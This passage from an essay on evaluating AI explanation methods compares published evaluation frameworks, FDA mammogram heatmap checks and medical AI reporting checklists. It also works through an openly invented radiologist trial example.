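All three procedures require the question to be stated before it is answered, and a plausible-looking explanation is not enough for any of them. They differ in what counts as a correct answer. In the earlier suppressor variable example, an attribution that gave the suppressor a high score would do well on a removal test, so it could meet the checklist's faithfulness criterion if the stated goal was to describe the model. It would fail under the six steps if the users needed to know which features are related to the target.

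The *Dead Salmons* workflow allows either question, as long as researchers declare which one they chose. They could still choose the question that favours their preferred explanation, but readers could see that choice and treat it as an assumption.

### Do people have to test the explanation?

The procedures conflict most openly over trials with people. Moshkovitz and colleagues call such trials perhaps the strongest evidence that an explanation is useful. If a trial is impossible, they accept an automated metric that earlier experiments have shown to predict how well people do the task. Haufe and colleagues consult users at the start but include no trial among their six steps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* places usability studies outside its framework because they measure what people understand rather than whether the explanation fits the system.

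Haufe and colleagues call human judgement important but insufficient. Experts may reject a correct explanation because the model has found a pattern nobody knew about, or accept a wrong one because they share its mistake. A trial that measures decisions doesn't fully solve this, since people may gradually adapt their judgement to incorrect explanations. The random heatmaps that improved people's accuracy on hotel reviews support this.

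Moshkovitz and colleagues would agree that asking users whether an explanation seems plausible or faithful proves little. They want trials to measure performance on a task. They object to researchers optimising a metric without checking whether it predicts anything useful, as happened with the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders.

These arguments mostly concern different claims. Researchers who claim that an explanation helps people decide need evidence about people, but a trial with users cannot settle whether the explanation describes the model correctly. Many papers make both claims but test only one.

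Trials are expensive, which is a reason to put them last. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), do so in *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for medical devices. Explanations must first pass three automated checks:

- **Consistency:** a small change to the image should not change the explanation much.
- **Plausibility:** the explanation should match what experts would mark.
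- **Fidelity:** it should match what the model actually relies on.

They tried the checks on 150 artificial mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. When they changed the radiation dose or rotated the image, the model's accuracy was stable, but the heatmaps varied noticeably. Of the two heatmap methods they compared, the one that located the lesions better also depended more on what the network had learned. They did not run the trial with radiologists.

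Testing plausibility before fidelity is risky for some purposes. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Lago and colleagues describe a flawed classifier that relies on patient information in the background of a scan. A heatmap that marks this information is faithful but implausible. Under their order of tests, evaluators could reject the method before checking its fidelity, even though an engineer would need this heatmap to find the flaw.

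### Rewriting a claim about radiologists

Haufe and colleagues describe a common hope for medical heatmaps. A radiologist would probably trust an AI's cancer diagnosis if the heatmap showed that it was based on tissue the radiologist also considers cancerous. Suppose a team reports such work with the sentence "Our heatmaps help radiologists trust the model". The sentence contains no question, no comparison and no result that would refute it. (The details and figures below are invented.)

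The team starts with the audience, radiologists who decide whether to recall each patient for further tests. Its model flags mammograms that may show cancer, and the heatmap is supposed to help the radiologists tell correct flags from false alarms. This purpose replaces "trust" with a goal closer to the one Freiesleben and König recommend, which is to give people grounds for deciding whether to trust the model.

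The difference matters. Suppose radiologists read 200 flagged mammograms from past patients, of whom 160 had cancer:

| | Flag alone | Flag and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer patients recalled | 144 of 160 | 152 of 160 |
| Healthy patients recalled | 24 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Flags followed | 84% | 92% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% |

The heatmaps succeed by the standard in the original sentence, because radiologists follow the model more often, but the radiologists' accuracy stays the same. However, a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary recall. If a missed cancer counts as five points and an unnecessary recall as one, the radiologists' mistakes total 104 points without the heatmaps and 72 with them.

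Even that would not show that the heatmaps contain useful information. Radiologists who followed every flag without looking at the image would lose only 40 points. The heatmaps might just have made the radiologists more likely to follow the flags, so the team needs a third group that sees sham heatmaps, which mark a random region.

Next, the team has to say what the heatmap is about. A natural question is which region of the image most raised the model's cancer score. One way to make this precise is to replace the marked region with healthy-looking tissue, do the same with a random region of equal size, and compare the results:

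effect = average of (score with the random region replaced − score with the marked region replaced)

The average is over flagged mammograms from the hospitals that will use the model. If the marked regions matter more than random ones, the effect is above zero. The full statement then looks like this:

| Element | Statement |
|---|---|
| Audience | Radiologists who decide whether to recall patients the model has flagged |
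| Question | Which region of this mammogram most raised the cancer score? |
| Estimand | The effect defined above |
| Comparison for the heatmaps | Heatmaps computed from copies of the network with random weights |
| Comparison for the radiologists | The flag alone, and the flag with a sham heatmap |
| Task measure | Points lost, with five for a missed cancer and one for an unnecessary recall |
| Refuting result | Heatmaps from random networks have as large an effect, or radiologists lose as many points with sham heatmaps as with real ones |

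The team should also fix the number of cases in advance. In the example, radiologists without heatmaps correctly dismissed 16 of the 40 false alarms, or 40%. The team would need about 97 independent decisions on false alarms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% at the usual 0.05 significance threshold. Before recruiting anyone, it could use the values that Guo and colleagues define to estimate how much the radiologists' decisions could improve.

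The two refuting results are independent. If only the second occurs, the heatmaps describe the model correctly but do not help radiologists. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that this could happen when a heatmap marks a lesion the radiologist had already found and adds nothing about the diagnosis or what to do next.

The team should also report the statement's limits. The statement does not cover cancers that the model failed to flag. Radiologists should not treat every mark as suspicious tissue, since the model may be using the marked region as a suppressor.

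### Must definitions come first?

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define a problem before designing a method for it. Moshkovitz and colleagues also think the field has reversed the natural order, but are less strict. They would let researchers start from an application or a desirable property and keep developing new methods, as long as the definitions, tests and uses eventually fit together.

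Moshkovitz and colleagues expect more explainability methods to add to the confusion, because the field has no clear measure of progress. They consider the objection that explainability might develop as deep learning did, with successful methods coming long before a theory of why they worked. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure, because anyone could see that a new network made better predictions. Srinivas hopes that explainability will one day have an equivalent of ImageNet, the image classification challenge that computer vision researchers accepted as their benchmark.

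The reply is convincing, but it supports a slightly different conclusion. ImageNet gave researchers a shared test without defining what it means to see. If computer vision is the example to follow, explainability needs agreed tasks and measures more urgently than a definition of "explanation". Moshkovitz and colleagues seem undecided about this. They do not recommend a universal benchmark, because users and tasks vary between fields, yet they list what the ImageNet for XAI would be as an open problem.

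A shared standard could also entrench a mistaken idea. If conferences had required removal tests, for example, researchers would have had a strong reason to develop methods that give scores to suppressors. This is a reason not to require everyone to use the same definition or test. It is a weaker objection to the checklist, which only requires researchers to state their own.

Moshkovitz and colleagues answer a related worry, that many existing methods are too flawed to build a theory on. The foundations they have in mind include goals and tests that future methods could use, as well as theorems about existing methods.

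Developers with a faulty model may also object that they need a tool now and cannot wait years for a theory. Three quarters of the survey's respondents said the methods had helped, which gives this objection some support. Moshkovitz and colleagues call it shortsighted to neglect foundations, because a good theory can save researchers from wasting effort on dead ends. That is true of the field as a whole, but it doesn't help developers who need to fix a model now.

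A better answer is that trying a method requires less than making a claim about it. Stefanowski's team used heatmaps to repair the networks misled by neckties without needing to define a correct heatmap. They would need that definition to claim that their heatmaps are correct. Stating a method's purpose and the result that would refute a claim about it also takes much less time than completing all six steps.

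### Is research on model internals exempt?

Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods meant to be useful to particular people. They exempt research that studies model internals mainly for scientific understanding. This seems reasonable, since a study of how a network adds numbers has no obvious users to recruit.

The exemption makes the researchers' statistics harder to interpret. In their survey, 31% of the papers were mainly about concept-based explanations, a category that includes SAEs, and 19% were mainly about mechanistic interpretability. The two groups overlap, and an unknown number of these papers would qualify for the exemption. The total used to calculate the 11% figure for user studies therefore includes some papers that, by the researchers' own argument, did not need a user study.

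Claims that are exempt from user studies still need evidence. The *Dead Salmons* workflow applies directly to claims about circuits and SAE features. A researcher who reports that a circuit carries out a task would need null models and an estimate of uncertainty, even if she never mentions a user. If she also promises that the circuit will help engineers make the model safer, that claim about usefulness is not exempt from user studies.

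### Have journals and conferences adopted such rules?

No major machine learning conference appears to require any of the three procedures. ICML accepted the paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues as a position paper, but this does not oblige ICML reviewers to use the checklist.

Medical imaging has gone further, and many researchers there use CLAIM, a checklist for papers on AI that first appeared in 2020. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) presents a revision that 72 physicians, AI scientists, journal editors and statisticians helped to develop. Its 44 items include specifying the hypothesis in advance and describing any methods used to explain the model.

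Researchers do not always follow a reporting checklist. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) examines 421 studies against the original version of the checklist. The median study reported 68% of the items that applied to it. One item covers explanation methods and how the researchers validated them, and at least half of the studies it applied to left it out. Compliance was higher in studies published after the checklist than in earlier ones, though other changes in the field could explain the difference, and it did not keep rising after 2020. Over the same period, researchers became less likely to report what their results meant for practice, including the model's intended use.

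Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, argue that CLAIM and similar checklists do not deal adequately with explanations. Their 14-item alternative begins with the purpose of the explanation. Clinicians use four-point scales to rate how relevant, coherent and actionable the explanations are, and developers report other properties such as correctness and consistency. "Coherent" here means that an explanation agrees with what clinicians already believe, so it is useful that correctness is a separate item. A wider panel of experts has yet to agree on a final version of the checklist.

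Lago and colleagues designed a card on which a manufacturer would describe an explanation method, its audience, its task, its known failures and its test results. They work for the FDA, but the card is a research proposal and sets no pass marks. Sarpong and Commey have also proposed a machine-readable reporting checklist for feature attribution.

Companies that test AI models for dangerous capabilities also often omit details that readers need to judge the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A company would state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what would falsify its conclusions, and whether it had registered those conditions beforehand. Few papers on explanation methods contain anything like this. However, the standard covers only reporting,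 so a company could satisfy it and still run a poor test. A checklist for explanations would have the same weakness.

STREAM also lets a company withhold a detail from its public report if publishing it would be dangerous. The company can instead give the detail to an independent body, which confirms in the report that it has seen the information. Similarly, Alex's bank, which may regard its network as a trade secret, could have an independent examiner test the network and the explanations, then send Alex the examiner's statement with his letter.
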